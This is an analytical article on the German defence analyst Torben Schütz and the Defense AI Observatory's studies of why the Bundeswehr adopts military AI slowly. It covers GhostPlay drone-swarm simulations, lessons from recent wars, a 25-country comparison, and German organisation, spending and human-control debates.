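# Torben Schütz on German and European adoption of military AI

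## Schütz's career and the Defense AI Observatory

Torben Schütz is a German defence analyst who works on European armaments policy, military capabilities and how armed forces adopt new technology. Since 2021 much of his writing has dealt with military artificial intelligence (AI), usually with Heiko Borchert and Joseph Verbovszky of the Defense AI Observatory (DAIO). DAIO is a research group at Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg, one of two universities that belong to the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr. The three have tried to explain why the Bundeswehr is slow to adopt AI even though Germany has an established arms industry and decades of civilian AI research.

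On 27 February 2022, three days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, Chancellor Olaf Scholz declared a Zeitenwende, or "turning point", and with it a change in German defence policy. The government followed with a special fund (Sondervermögen) of €100 billion for Bundeswehr procurement outside the regular budget. Six weeks after the speech, Schütz, Verbovszky and Borchert published "Beware of Potemkin", warning in the subtitle that the German rethink risked reinforcing old habits.

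### From armaments policy to AI

Schütz studied political science in Hanover. From 2013 to 2016 he was a project assistant at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), a Berlin think tank, on two projects that tracked European military capabilities and the defence sector. He then worked as an independent policy adviser while he was an associate fellow at the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), and from February 2020 to January 2021 he was DGAP's research fellow for armament policy. In February 2021 he became a doctoral researcher in Hamburg, at the chair that houses DAIO. These dates come from his Helmut Schmidt University staff page, *Torben Schütz*, the most exact of his published biographies.

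The other biographies agree on the order of events but differ on details. IP Quarterly's *Torben Schütz*, an author page last updated in January 2023, lists him as an associate fellow at DGAP two years after his research post there ended, so his DGAP and Hamburg affiliations evidently overlapped. His title at DAIO is "research fellow" in some places and "research associate" in others. The most recent biography, Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Torben Schütz*, lists him as a senior expert on European security policy at the foundation from 2024 to 2026. It names no later employer and still calls him a PhD candidate. The biographies do not establish where he works now or whether he has finished the doctorate.

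Schütz turned to AI fairly late in his career. His publication list at Helmut Schmidt University runs from a 2017 brief on military logistics, written with Zoe Stanley-Lockman, through air and missile defence to a 2020 paper, one of the few he wrote alone, on how the US security establishment turned to commercial space companies. His work on defence budgets at DGAP is part of the same line of research. He came to AI as an armaments researcher, and he asks the questions of that field about what a force can do with a technology, who supplies it and who pays.

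### The observatory and its three authors

DAIO monitors how armed forces use AI, along three lines of work. The first covers military culture, concept development and organisational change. The second, which Schütz oversaw, is called "conflict pictures and conflict dynamics". It covers how present and future wars unfold and what experience armed forces gain in them with new technology. The third covers the defence industry and how new technology affects it.

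Borchert co-directs DAIO with the political theorist Gary Schaal. Borchert holds a doctorate from the University of St. Gallen and runs a consultancy, Borchert Consulting & Research. According to *Heiko Borchert*, a profile published by the Estonian defence think tank ICDS, he has helped set up European consortia for defence technology and was "instrumental" in several export campaigns of large European arms companies. Verbovszky, DAIO's research fellow for the defence industry, previously worked on strategic analysis and international coordination in defence companies. He wrote his doctoral thesis at the Bundeswehr university in Munich on what he calls German structural pacifism, a policy process that rewards conformity with the country's post-war identity over military effectiveness.

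Borchert, Schütz and Verbovszky write jointly, so it is hard to say which idea is whose. *Master and Servant* (2023), their study of Germany, does not assign chapters to authors, but some of its ideas can be traced to earlier work. The concept of structural pacifism is Verbovszky's. Schütz and another co-author had already applied the concept of socio-technological imaginaries (roughly, a society's shared pictures of the future a technology should bring) to space policy. Borchert had written about the Bundeswehr's first attempt to network its forces, in the 2000s. It would be wrong to credit Schütz with the study's whole explanation or to treat him as a junior contributor. He is also one of the three editors of *The Very Long Game* (2024), a volume of 25 country studies that grew out of DAIO's work.

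### Basic terms

Defence AI is any AI that armed forces use, whatever the task. The German examples in *Master and Servant* include an app that measures soldiers and suggests a clothing size, and the image processing that the IRIS-T air-to-air missile uses to recognise infrared decoys. Borchert and colleagues define the term this broadly because they think the German debate focuses too readily on autonomous weapons. But they concede that AI is difficult to distinguish from ordinary automation in equipment already in service, so any count of the Bundeswehr's AI systems depends on where one draws the line.

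To sort the field they use a scheme from DARPA, the US defence research agency, which distinguishes three waves of AI:

- First-wave systems apply rules that human experts have written down. A combat simulation in which programmers script the enemy's moves in advance works like this.
- Second-wave systems learn statistical patterns from large sets of data. The German Navy is developing one with the university in Hamburg to classify underwater sounds. Its weakness is the data, which somebody has to collect, label and check.
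- Third-wave systems, in DARPA's description, "understand and reason in context". A military example would be a drone swarm whose members share out the tasks of a mission among themselves and reassign them as the defender reacts.

The third category describes a research goal more than a method, and its border with the second is blurred. The swarms that DAIO's partners train learn by trial and error in simulation, which is still statistical learning, though from experience the program generates itself. Large language models also fit the scheme badly, because they learn from data like second-wave systems but do some of the reasoning in context that DARPA reserved for the third wave.

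In military usage, a common operational picture is a shared, continuously updated display of where forces are and what they are doing. AI can help merge the sensor data behind it, recognise objects and suggest courses of action. The German Navy, for instance, wants an underwater picture that combines data from its own sensors with geographical data and the positions of offshore infrastructure.

Software-defined defence means separating a weapon system's software from its hardware so that updates can improve the system during its service life. General Michael Vetter, the defence ministry's chief information officer at the time of the 2023 study, illustrated the idea with the Panzerhaubitze 2000, a German-made howitzer used by Ukraine. Ukrainian developers wrote an app that speeds up target assignment without any change to the gun, and crews can fire and drive off before the enemy shoots back.

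### GhostPlay

DAIO is part of GhostPlay, a project that uses AI to develop military tactics in a simulated battlefield. HENSOLDT (2021), a German sensor maker taking part in the project, announced it in November 2021, with completion planned for late 2024. "Ghost" is the simulation, and "Play" is the algorithms that choose tactics inside it. In the original scenario, a drone swarm attacks a valuable target defended by ground-based air defence, and each side learns to defeat the other.

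*Erfolg braucht Taktik*, by Borchert, Brandlhuber and Schaal, gives the fullest account of how this works. Two of the three direct DAIO, and the other is chief technology officer of 21strategies, a company that adapted its decision software from financial trading. They argue that conventional simulations need people to script the opponent, which is so laborious that analysts run few scenarios, and the results hold only for those few. GhostPlay instead lets the attacker ("red") and the defender ("blue") train against each other without a script by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earn a reward. The computer can then run the engagement a very large number of times and count how often a tactic succeeds.

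An office of the German Army used this for a project named Wild Hornets, which studied how helicopters could use small drones, launched in flight, against a capable air defence. The team modelled a stretch of Bavarian countryside near Roth and Neumarkt from survey data, with vegetation and weather, because the drones were to fly at treetop height. The defending side started with a model of the Gepard anti-aircraft tank and received more weapons as the project went on. The main finding, after more than 1.2 million simulation runs, was that having more drones was not enough to succeed. A short-range defence destroyed large, poorly controlled swarms with relative ease, and a swarm of 12 to 16 drones that coordinated themselves was more likely to succeed than 100 that could not.

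The project also produced a search tactic. Reconnaissance drones usually sweep an area in parallel lines, which makes them predictable. The Wild Hornets drones start with a map of the probability that the target is at each position. When they observe a position and find nothing, they lower its probability, allowing for the chance that they missed the target. If the target is at a position with probability p, and a drone flying over would notice it with probability d, then by Bayes' rule the probability falls to p(1 − d)/(1 − pd) after a pass that finds nothing. With hypothetical values of 0.3 for p and 0.8 for d, it falls to about 0.08. The drones plan their path on the updated map, and their flight looks random to an observer on the ground.

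The comparison of 12 to 16 drones with 100 is striking, but the paper gives the ranking without the success rates behind it, and the people reporting it built the system. The outcome depends heavily on low flight, and the team acknowledges that, according to public information, drones of this type could not yet fly that low. The only trial outside simulation took place on 2 May 2024, when the team flew parts of the tactic with real drones at Erding air base. It showed that the software transfers to hardware, but did not test the tactic against a working air defence.

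Janes, the defence publisher, reports that a successor project called GhostPlay@SEA will simulate naval tactics, with the sonar and torpedo maker Atlas Elektronik joining Hensoldt, 21strategies, the university in Hamburg and Borchert's consultancy.

### Who pays, and what follows from it

dtec.bw, the Bundeswehr's centre for research on digitalisation and technology, funds GhostPlay and, through it, DAIO. The German government decided in 2020 to set up the centre with €500 million, and the European Union finances it from NextGenerationEU, its pandemic recovery programme. A Bundeswehr body therefore funds research on the Bundeswehr, and one of the researchers, Borchert, has a different kind of interest because his firm belongs to the consortium. *Master and Servant* discloses the link to GhostPlay and dtec.bw on its opening pages and the consortium with Borchert's firm in the chapter on projects.

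The tie becomes delicate in the study's recommendations. Borchert and colleagues advise the Bundeswehr to "put a premium on fully leveraging ongoing projects" that use AI to generate simulated forces in high-performance simulations. GhostPlay fits that description closely, though the passage does not name it. They also suggest that Germany could offer its allies training against AI-driven opponents, and that a simulated environment could help certify new AI systems before the forces use them. Three of the study's four lines of advice therefore involve, at least in part, the kind of product the consortium makes.

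The study's preference for third-wave AI raises a similar difficulty, because the authors' partners sell it. The study criticises the defence ministry for relying on masses of data, which armed forces mostly lack, and recommends DARPA's scheme as a better guide. When Hensoldt took a stake in 21strategies, the two companies advertised their partnership in the same terms, as Defense Advancement's *HENSOLDT and 21strategies Collaborate on Next-Generation AI for Defense Systems* records. The argument may still be right, since data from real combat are scarce and an enemy who jams radio links can cut off what there is.

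None of this makes the findings about Germany false, and most of them do not concern GhostPlay. The study cites published strategies and budget laws for its account of government strategy and the general budget, so anyone can check it. Its account of rival offices relies on interviews with senior Bundeswehr and industry figures, more than a dozen in all, and its estimate that Germany spends around €50 million a year on defence AI software rests largely on unpublished project budgets. Outsiders can check neither source, and some of the anonymous interviewees may work on the projects under discussion. The study also criticises the ministry that funded it, calling its AI strategy "fuzzy" and the bureaucracy an obstacle to new ideas, which one would not expect from a commissioned advertisement. Harsh criticism can also help sell a product, but while this objection applies to some extent to the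 passages on simulation, it hardly applies to the chapters on political culture, whose diagnosis goes back to Verbovszky's thesis and leads to no product.

The commercial interest is Borchert's. The published biographies of Schütz and Verbovszky mention no role in any of the consortium's companies, although both worked in a group the project financed. The advice on simulation lacks an outside judgement of GhostPlay. *Master and Servant* describes the project's aims but does not assess its results. The later paper on Wild Hornets says military experts found the tactics realistic and promising, but does not name the experts or explain how they reached that view.

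## What recent wars and 25 countries show about military AI

Schütz and his co-authors base their explanation of Germany's slowness on the general claim that technology changes armed forces only if their concepts, culture and organisation change with it. They developed this claim for drones before applying it to AI. In *Beware the Hype*, Borchert, Schütz and Verbovszky (2021) examined four wars that many analysts had called game changing and concluded that none was.

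### Four wars before 2022

The four conflicts were those in eastern Ukraine after 2014, Syria, Libya, and Nagorno-Karabakh, where Armenia and Azerbaijan fought in 2020. The authors chose them because they no longer fitted the pattern of counterinsurgency and outside intervention that had dominated since the Cold War. Working mostly from published sources, they studied how drones, air defence and electronic warfare (jamming or deceiving an enemy's radios, radars and satellite navigation) worked together. They acknowledge that this focus came from GhostPlay.

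They apply a strict test for innovation. In their view, a force that replaces a crewed jet with a drone but otherwise flies the same mission has only imitated. By that standard, most of what they saw was old. Turkey first used drones and jamming to win control of the air, then attacked ground targets, as Western air forces had done for thirty years. In eastern Ukraine, Russian drones found targets for artillery, and armour and infantry followed, much as Soviet planners had imagined decades earlier.

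They argue that the fighting was decided by how well each side connected its sensors, commanders and weapons. In eastern Ukraine, for example, Russia jammed the Ukrainian army's old radios, so the Ukrainians switched to commercial radios and mobile phones. Russian forces could then locate the phones, often with drones, and shell the people using them. In Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan flew old An-2 farm planes towards Armenian air defences as bait and struck the batteries that fired at them. Armenia made this easier by keeping three of its four modern S-300 systems away from the battlefield, and the authors doubt that the trick would work against a stronger defence.

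The Libyan commander Khalifa Haftar is the closest thing to a control case. He had drones and several foreign backers, among them the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Russia's Wagner Group, but his forces could not combine what they supplied. Turkey's engineers improved the software of its drones during the campaign, while the Chinese-made drones on Haftar's side had no comparable support. Borchert and colleagues rightly call this evidence weak. Russia and Turkey integrated their forces better than their opponents did, but they were also larger and richer, and four cases are too few to separate the effect of integration from that of size and wealth. The result also depends partly on the definition of innovation, because if only a new concept counts, a weapon in a familiar role can never be revolutionary, however much it destroys.

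The study also contains little direct evidence about AI. It found no battlefield on which humans shared command with algorithms, and people planned and ran every operation it describes. Applying its lesson to AI relies on an analogy, which is reasonable because software also needs someone to connect it to sensors and weapons. But a drone that steers itself might change more than one steered by a human pilot.

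The study also offers an explanation for the hype. Drones film their own successes and armies publish the footage, a practice the study calls "warstreaming". Jamming produces no such footage, so observers who judge from video will overrate drones and underrate electronic warfare.

Its other new term, "War as a Service", describes a government lending an ally a complete military package. Turkey, for instance, gave Azerbaijan drones together with training, operational planning, advisers and engineers. The same three authors developed the idea in RSIS's *War as a Service* (2021), a commentary for a Singapore school of international studies. It matters for the general claim because it suggests that a country without the concepts and organisation to use a technology may be able to borrow them, provided that its aims match the supplier's and it can fit the foreign units into its own forces. Domestic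 industry can be an obstacle. Poland's decision to buy 24 Turkish drones in 2021 drew criticism because Polish firms reportedly could have supplied similar ones.

The two texts differ on how new War as a Service is. The study presents it as the one novelty that stands out from the four wars, whereas the commentary concedes that states have helped allies in this way since at least the early modern era. The study also warns, unlike the commentary, that a recipient may innovate less because the supplier decides how to fight.

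### Ukraine after 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion was a harder test of the 2021 conclusions. At first, drones still found targets for artillery to destroy, as they had for Russia in the same region eight years earlier. Euromaidan Press' *Spiegel*, drawing on the German magazine's reporting, recounts that in May 2022 a German-made reconnaissance drone found a Russian battalion crossing the Siverskyi Donets river and helped Ukrainian artillery destroy it.

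Borchert and colleagues had observed that none of their four wars saw mass use of drones, apart from loitering munitions, which circle over an area and dive onto a target. In Ukraine, both armies later used drones of all kinds in huge quantities. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article from the US Army War College, reports that open-source trackers counted roughly 2,800 strikes up to mid-2024 by the Russian Lancet, a single type of loitering munition. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Mapping the MilTech war* presents a report that divides four years of drone development into eight phases, a pace of change that "evolutionary" describes poorly.

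One speculation from 2021 was that armies might start to fly drones through a pilot's video goggles, as in drone racing, and that this could prove disruptive. First-person-view drones have since become one of the main weapons of the war. But the authors expected demand for spectacular footage to drive the change, and thought it would interest non-state groups in particular.

The best-known case of military AI is Operation Spider's Web of June 2025, in which Ukraine launched small drones at bombers on airfields deep inside Russia. Ukraine, which has reasons to advertise its technology, says that some of the drones used AI to reach their targets after losing the signal from their operators. If that is true, AI solved a real problem, since jamming is the most common way to stop a drone. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* cites the operation as an example of AI-assisted coordination that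 went from prototype to battlefield within one campaign. The operation also depended on smuggling the drones to within reach of the airfields, which AI could not have done.

Other AI products have failed at the front. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, reports that autonomous drones sent by American start-ups were error-prone and hard to repair, and that fairly basic jamming stopped them. The warning against hype is therefore good advice for anyone buying a single product, though it was too cautious about how far drones could change a war.

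The war also made operational experience more valuable. On 27 June 2022 Borchert and Schütz published "Die neue Währung heißt Einsatzerfahrung" ("The new currency is operational experience") in the Berlin newspaper Tagesspiegel, an article Helmut Schmidt University lists among Schütz's publications. German policy has since moved towards that view. Defence minister Boris Pistorius said at the ILA Berlin air show in 2026 that Ukraine's knowledge of drones and electronic warfare was of "extraordinary value" to Germany and its allies, as Odessa Journal's *Boris Pistorius* (2026) reports. In *Scaling Innovation*, a policy brief from Schütz's former employer DGAP, Rácz and Ogryzko (2026) call Ukraine a laboratory of defence innovation and want to combine its ideas with European production and money.

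Borchert has since given reasons to doubt that what works in Ukraine will work elsewhere. His introduction to *The Very Long Game* notes that Ukraine merges data from every available source in ways that privacy and data-sharing rules would forbid in most EU and NATO countries. Some innovations credited to Ukraine also come from Western companies that have more freedom there than at home. As in the 2021 argument, an army that copies the software without the legal and organisational conditions around it may get little from it.

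"Survival of the Smartest?", the book's Ukraine chapter by Vitaliy Goncharuk, is DAIO's fullest later treatment of the war. Goncharuk calls it "the first conflict where both parties compete in and with AI" and writes that human control over autonomous weapons at the front increasingly looks like a formality. Keeping a person in the loop requires a radio link, which the enemy attacks. Borchert adds that Russia and Ukraine use AI for nearly identical purposes, from analysing data to guiding strikes, so neither gains much unless one finds a new way of fighting.

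### Six questions put to 25 countries

*The Very Long Game* extends the inquiry from wars to institutions. Its editors began commissioning the studies in 2022, and each author used open sources and expert interviews to answer the same six questions. Borchert alone wrote the introduction, which compares the countries, while Schütz co-wrote the German chapter.

| Question | Main finding across the 25 countries |
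|---|---|
| How does the country think about defence AI? | Most want to do existing tasks better, and few set specific goals |
| How does it develop it? | Most often in combination with uncrewed vehicles, chiefly for reconnaissance and targeting |
| How does it organise it? | Some, like the UK, created new offices; others, like Turkey, gave the task to an existing one |
| How does it fund it? | Spending runs from a few hundred thousand euros or dollars a year to almost $5 billion in the US |
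| How does it field it? | Mostly through experiments and single projects, or inside weapons bought abroad |
| How does it train for it? | Mostly by teaching soldiers to handle AI; fewer countries include industry |

Borchert finds three motives behind these efforts. Some governments are responding to a particular enemy, as the United States and China are to each other, Ukraine is to Russia, and Greece is to Turkey. France, Italy and Denmark mainly fear falling behind. The largest group, like the Dutch defence ministry, sees AI as a way to get more out of existing forces, and it tends to have the least clear priorities. The motives can overlap: Greece also fears falling behind, and all three apply to Taiwan.

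Whatever their motives, the countries all hope to analyse more data and decide faster, and hardly any plan to fight differently. All 25 work within what Borchert calls a human- and data-centred paradigm, in which people keep control and use second-wave AI, which learns patterns from large datasets. Only the United States has officially explored third-wave AI, through DARPA. Turkey and Ukraine are edging towards machines that act with less human control. Borchert concludes that no country is yet a real disruptor, though he admits that disruption usually becomes visible only in retrospect.

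Several chapters bear on the claim about culture and organisation. Canada has excellent civilian AI research and significant public funding for defence AI, but Robert Engen, who wrote its chapter, finds its forces badly placed to use either, and blames their structure, history and culture more than any technical shortcoming. Estonia is famous for digital government, but its military is conservative and has more urgent gaps to fill than AI. South Korea's technology companies find the defence industry unattractive to work with. Established arms industries can keep newcomers out in authoritarian states too, including China, Russia and Iran. Even in the United States, many projects stall between research and regular procurement, including some that worked well in trials.

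The 25-country comparison is better evidence than the four wars because it includes countries with good technology and poor adoption. One weakness is that the editors took their six questions from a standard military checklist that already covers doctrine, organisation and training, and authors who must write about organisation will find organisational problems. The book does not measure how much each factor contributes.

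Borchert acknowledges other limits. The studies describe the situation in late 2023 and early 2024. His summary sometimes treats a single project as a national priority, which can make a country look more advanced than it is. Budgets follow such different rules that he considers a ranking by spending useless, and he also thinks it is misleading to ask which nation leads. Outsiders can also struggle to tell when an army has used AI at all, because they see little of the software inside a missile or sensor.

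Hamilton and Hepworth, in *Book Review* (Australian Army Journal, 2025), call the book the most comprehensive analysis of its type to date and recommend it to policymakers and industry. They offer little criticism of its method. They accept Borchert's worry about data but draw a different conclusion from it.

### Why more data may not help

All the countries in the book describe data as their most important strategic asset. Borchert thinks this could slow them down. He argues that consumer internet companies can build AI from data that millions of users provide in return for free services, but armed forces have no such users. Enemies hide their behaviour, and major wars are rare, so the most valuable data hardly exist in peacetime. Collecting and labelling the available data takes people, computing power, energy and bandwidth, all of which become scarcer once fighting starts.

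Borchert adds two objections that would apply even if data were plentiful. First, data describe the past, and an opponent who knows what a system has learned will act differently. Second, most armed forces plan to gather data on central platforms, which requires connections that an enemy can jam. He concludes that combat needs decentralised systems that learn by acting in simulations and can cope with uncertainty.

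He names the Markov decision process as one mathematical tool for this. The world is in a state *s*, the program chooses an action *a*, and the world moves to a new state *s′* with probability P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), which brings some reward or loss. The program searches for the rule for choosing actions that has the highest expected total reward over the whole sequence, so it may accept a poor first move that keeps better ones open, as real tactics sometimes require. But the textbook version assumes that the program can see which state it is in and that the probabilities stay fixed. A commander with jammed sensors and an enemy who adapts can't count on either. Extensions of the method deal with both problems but need much more computation, and Borchert concedes that third-wave AI already needs a lot of computing power.

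The argument also conflates how a system learns with where it runs. Engineers can train an image-recognition program, which is second-wave AI, on a large central dataset and then install it on a drone, where it needs no connection and so keeps working under jamming.

Progress since 2024 further weakens the point about data scarcity. General-purpose models learn from public text, images and code, so they need few or no military examples to summarise reports, write software or help plan supplies. Many other military tasks never lacked data. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* argues that attention to targeting hides work such as that of the US Defense Logistics Agency, which cites more than 200 uses of AI and 55 models at various stages of deployment. Borchert's own survey found that almost half of the 25 countries use AI for maintenance and logistics. A data-centred strategy looks sensible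 for these purposes. In 2024 he also doubted that a drone swarm directed by a language model could devise tactics an enemy would find hard to copy. That doubt now carries less weight because models have become much better at planning, although a small drone still cannot carry the computers that the largest models need.

The war in Ukraine has eased the shortage in another way, because every drone with a camera records the battlefield. It is uncertain whether those recordings would help against a different enemy in other terrain. Hamilton and Hepworth expect data from earlier operations to represent future ones poorly, and expect adversaries to tamper with training data and with what sensors detect. They propose keeping the data-centred approach but letting specialists close to the front adapt the systems continually, which requires computing power and networks there.

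They also point out that developers who generate artificial data still have to make assumptions about future enemies and surroundings. This weakens the case for Borchert's alternative, because anyone who builds a simulated battlefield has to make such assumptions too. A program that trains there develops its tactics against the radars, weapons and terrain its makers put in.

So the argument is strongest for tactical decisions against an opponent who adapts, and weakest for object recognition and staff work. Borchert's own description of AI as a "bag full of methods" allows for this distinction, and he asks armed forces to say which method suits which task. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) calls for similar precision in the whole debate about military AI.

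## Why the German armed forces adopt AI slowly

In *Master and Servant*, Borchert and colleagues attribute Germany's slow adoption of defence AI more to politics than to technology. Drawing on documents and interviews, they trace a chain of causes from the country's post-war identity to small AI components inside large weapons programmes.

### From post-war identity to small additions

West Germany defined itself against its authoritarian past, and its politicians came to judge security policy by the catastrophes it must prevent. They drew the lessons "Never Again War", "Never Again Alone" and "Never Again Auschwitz". These lessons can conflict, for instance when allies ask for help in a war or when only force would stop a massacre. A policy then counts as right if it reconciles them in a way acceptable to the Chancellery, five ministries, the coalition parties and any small group in parliament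 able to block a decision. Before any committee discusses a proposal, officials therefore shape it to win the final vote. Verbovszky calls this structural pacifism, because officials put acceptance ahead of military effect.

The same caution affects technology policy. The federal AI strategy of 2018 and its 2020 update leave out defence. The defence ministry filled the gap in 2019 with a concept paper that presented AI mainly as a way to make existing processes more efficient. The ministry also wrote that "the Bundeswehr is not the driver of AI-related innovation" and that the forces would largely adapt civilian products.

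The way the Bundeswehr writes requirements also slows adoption. They describe what a force must be able to do without naming a technology. After three decades of political neglect, in which the forces struggled to keep basic functions going, planners knew little about what AI could add. They "could (and would) not request, what they did not know", as Borchert and colleagues put it. In principle, suppliers can still offer AI under a technology-neutral requirement. But if nobody on the buying side understands what AI would change, the offers will probably resemble the equipment already in service. In that case, the lack of knowledge is a bigger problem than the neutral wording, and teaching planners about AI might help as much as rewriting the requirements.

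So the German armed forces adopt AI piecemeal, as one function among many in a large development or procurement programme. This disrupts existing plans least, but it also makes it hard to tell what the AI contributes or whether it works.

The "master" in the study's title is the status quo. Soldiers have to imagine a future war but can pursue their ideas only through today's procedures. The "servant" is AI, which Germany sees as a humble tool under human command.

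The chain is plausible, but the authors do not test its links separately, and their later comparison of 25 countries weakens it. Most of those countries also add AI gradually to what they already do, and few share Germany's post-war identity, so structural pacifism can't be the only cause of gradual adoption. Neglect would slow any armed force, whatever its culture. The German Navy, for example, removed advanced technology from its ships to save money. Culture explains which uses of AI Germany preferred better than it explains the slow pace.

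### Command and reconnaissance first

The ministry had published no roadmap for defence AI, so Borchert and colleagues compiled their own table of development work. Its 20 entries include both whole projects and single strands of FCAS, the European air combat programme. Six entries are for command, three for reconnaissance and three for support. Only Wild Hornets, the drone-swarm study that used GhostPlay, is solely for weapons effects. The remaining seven cut across these categories, and at least three of those, including FCAS and a planned Franco-German tank system, are meant to connect sensors to weapons. Borchert and colleagues are right that few projects concentrated on weapons, but the count of one overstates the imbalance.

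One interviewee gave a political reason for the focus on common operational pictures, saying that they are inconspicuous and so let the Bundeswehr find out what AI does well and badly. But the forces also needed better operational pictures, so the focus alone does not prove political caution.

MITA, a "military internet of things" for tactical reconnaissance, is typical. Its software automatically merges data from sensors spread over a wide area into a three-dimensional picture of enemy movements and identifies intruders in real time. BWI, the Bundeswehr's state-owned IT company, and Helsing, a German defence AI start-up, demonstrated it in a live experiment at the end of 2022.

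The ministry was already using another system, Preview, to warn of international crises. Preview analyses publicly available information in several languages and calculates more than 60 indicators. Users can see how each indicator has changed over time and read the sources behind it. The database goes back to 2015, so they can also check what the system would have forecast for past events. These features make Preview easier to examine than most military AI. At the time of the study, however, it did not combine public information with classified data, and nobody had connected it to the Bundeswehr's operational pictures.

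The authors see a military drawback in this preference too: a single picture for everyone encourages central command, which is vulnerable to jamming.

### A divided organisation

Two directorates of the defence ministry share responsibility for defence AI. The Directorate-General for Cyber/IT sets the guidelines for digitalisation and favours a common "AI backbone", meaning one set of algorithms for many tasks. The Directorate-General for Planning works out which capabilities the forces will need. Its desk officer for defence AI chairs a semi-formal network in which people from across the Bundeswehr exchange information.

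The services have great freedom to follow their own digital plans, and in 2023 they were far apart:

- The Army had published its own AI position paper in 2019 and was setting up a centre for software development, data and testing.
- The Luftwaffe, Germany's air force, believed that within 15 years it could not command air operations without AI. It had one desk officer for the subject, and it had split digitalisation and innovation between two other people.
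- The Navy had done least, but its new chief had created a post for innovation and digitalisation and wanted to start projects outside the normal planning process.

A service that gives people and money to a joint project has less left for its own projects. Borchert and colleagues found that the services therefore waited to see what the ministry would do, while "local kingdoms" formed and shared too little information. The planned combat clouds, networks through which weapons and headquarters exchange data, are an example of what can result. The Bundeswehr wanted a joint cloud, FCAS and the tank programme were each developing one, and the American F-35 jets that Germany had ordered would bring another, but nobody had explained how these would fit together.

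These problems can arise without a pacifist culture, since services compete for money in most countries. The paper describes German defence AI as a "grassroot movement" of motivated people who push their own projects. The disorder also had a benefit, because a stronger central authority might have stopped some of these projects.

### The €50 million estimate

No public figure existed for German spending on defence AI, because the ministry funds most of the research within larger programmes. Borchert and colleagues put spending on AI software development at around €50 million a year, but they call this a rough estimate, and the figures behind it vary widely in quality.

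| Part of the estimate | Amount per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Three projects at the Bundeswehr university in Hamburg | €5–7.5 million | Combined four-year budget of €20–30 million |
| MissionLab, a test centre at the Bundeswehr university in Munich | About €5 million | Total budget of around €20 million |
| Next Generation Weapon System, the fighter and drones at the core of FCAS | Low two-digit millions | The authors' speculation |
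| AI share of the special fund | Low single-digit millions | Speculation from a €16 million budget line |
| Projects the authors did not know about | Not stated | A reserve |

Only the two university entries, which total €10–12.5 million and make up at most a quarter of the estimate, are based on project budgets with stated totals. If "low two-digit" means 10 to 30 and "low single-digit" means 1 to 3, the known projects cost between €21 million and about €46 million, and the reserve has to supply between about €4 million and €29 million. Even the firmest entry is doubtful, because one of the three Hamburg projects develops AI to diagnose faults on the International Space Station, and the calculation counts whole project budgets, which pay for more than software. The estimate is good enough to show that Germany spent tens of millions of euros rather than hundreds of millions, but not to compare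 it with another country or identify a trend over time.

The law on the special fund allocates a much larger sum, €422 million, to research, development and AI. Spread evenly over the fund's planned five years, that would be about €84 million a year. But this money also pays for digital infrastructure and research unrelated to AI, and the corresponding part of the 2023 budget was only €16 million, some of it for navigation equipment. Treating the €422 million as Germany's military AI budget therefore overstates that budget, probably by a lot.

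The 2023 figure, whatever it was, is now out of date. In November 2026 the Bundeswehr planned to spend about €50 million on a single AI tool that collects and analyses public information from the internet, according to hartpunkt's *Internet Reconnaissance* (2026). This tool, which is in the same field as Preview, would cost about as much as the estimate for a whole year of software development, although a purchase price and a year's development spending are not directly comparable.

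### Human control and the case for restraint

German officers in the study agree that people must stay in charge. Lieutenant General Ansgar Rieks, then deputy chief of the Luftwaffe, rejected autonomous weapons "we can no longer control". Rear Admiral Christian Bock and a co-author argued that AI cannot replace human values, trust or comradeship. Borchert and colleagues read such statements as evidence that the Bundeswehr's leaders share a vision of AI's role and communicate it to the public.

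One interviewee described the purpose of defence AI as "humanitarian precision". The phrase makes faster and more accurate force acceptable to a society that dislikes risk and war, and so helps the Bundeswehr appear legitimate. The paper does not show how common this view is.

Their main objection is that the debate almost always turns to lethal autonomous weapons and so offers little help with other systems, such as an early-warning program whose users may trust its forecasts too much. They also found the ministry's guidance on applying ethical principles vague. As a practical alternative, they suggest value-based engineering, in which developers define the values at stake and build them into the design. An international standard sets out such a process, and a German standard for trustworthy AI breaks a value down into measurable criteria, then into indicators and things a tester can observe.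 In a hypothetical case, the value could be human control, the criterion that an operator can stop an attack, and the observation how many seconds before impact the stop command still works. This makes the principle testable, but someone still has to decide how many seconds are enough. GhostPlay's partners were exploring the international standard, so here too the authors recommend something close to their own project.

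Arms-control researchers see more merit in restraint. Thomas Reinhold of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt works on how to limit military uses of AI. He writes in *Artificial intelligence, semiconductors, and the new geopolitics of security* (2026) that armed forces used to adopt new technology after long periods of assessment, prototyping and debate, but now often rush it into ongoing wars before anyone can judge the consequences. In his view, the debate about meaningful human control is falling behind, while systems in use already make it hard to separate human judgement from machine execution. He counts Helsing's work for Germany as part of this trend, and asks what assessment can still achieve if it begins only after forces have fielded a weapon.

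Reinhold's argument makes German caution look more reasonable, though he is not replying to *Master and Servant*. A country that has not yet bought a weapon can still decide what controls it must have, whereas rules written after the purchase tend to fit the product. Borchert and colleagues judge policy mainly by military effectiveness, although they concede that fear of repeating the past helped to stabilise German democracy. Someone who values arms control for its own sake could accept their whole causal explanation and still regard slow adoption as partly a success.

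Delay is useful only if somebody uses the time, though. If the ministry's guidance was as vague as the authors found, Germany accepted the military disadvantages of waiting and got few usable rules in return. Reinhold wants assessment to become faster and technically better informed, which is compatible with the authors' interest in engineering standards. They disagree mainly about whether rules should come before purchases or develop alongside them.

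### A roadmap and a way to certify AI

The first recommendation in *Master and Servant* is a capability roadmap. The Bundeswehr would state for each of its four areas (command, reconnaissance, effects and support) whether it needs first-, second- or third-wave AI. It would separate joint goals from those of a single service, identify gaps and rank projects to close them. It would also set dates by which the AI should reach a given level of maturity. This would fix a defect in the 2019 concept paper, which recommended pilot projects without specifying which capability they should improve. Large language models already fit DARPA's waves poorly, so a plan built around those waves could become outdated, though dates and measurable results would be useful under any classification.

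Borchert and colleagues also want a new way to certify AI. The original manufacturer of a weapon can resist changes by others. It has a commercial reason to do so, but also a legitimate one, because it remains ultimately responsible for the weapon even if a software company alters how it behaves. This could make software-defined defence unworkable, since it depends on frequent updates.

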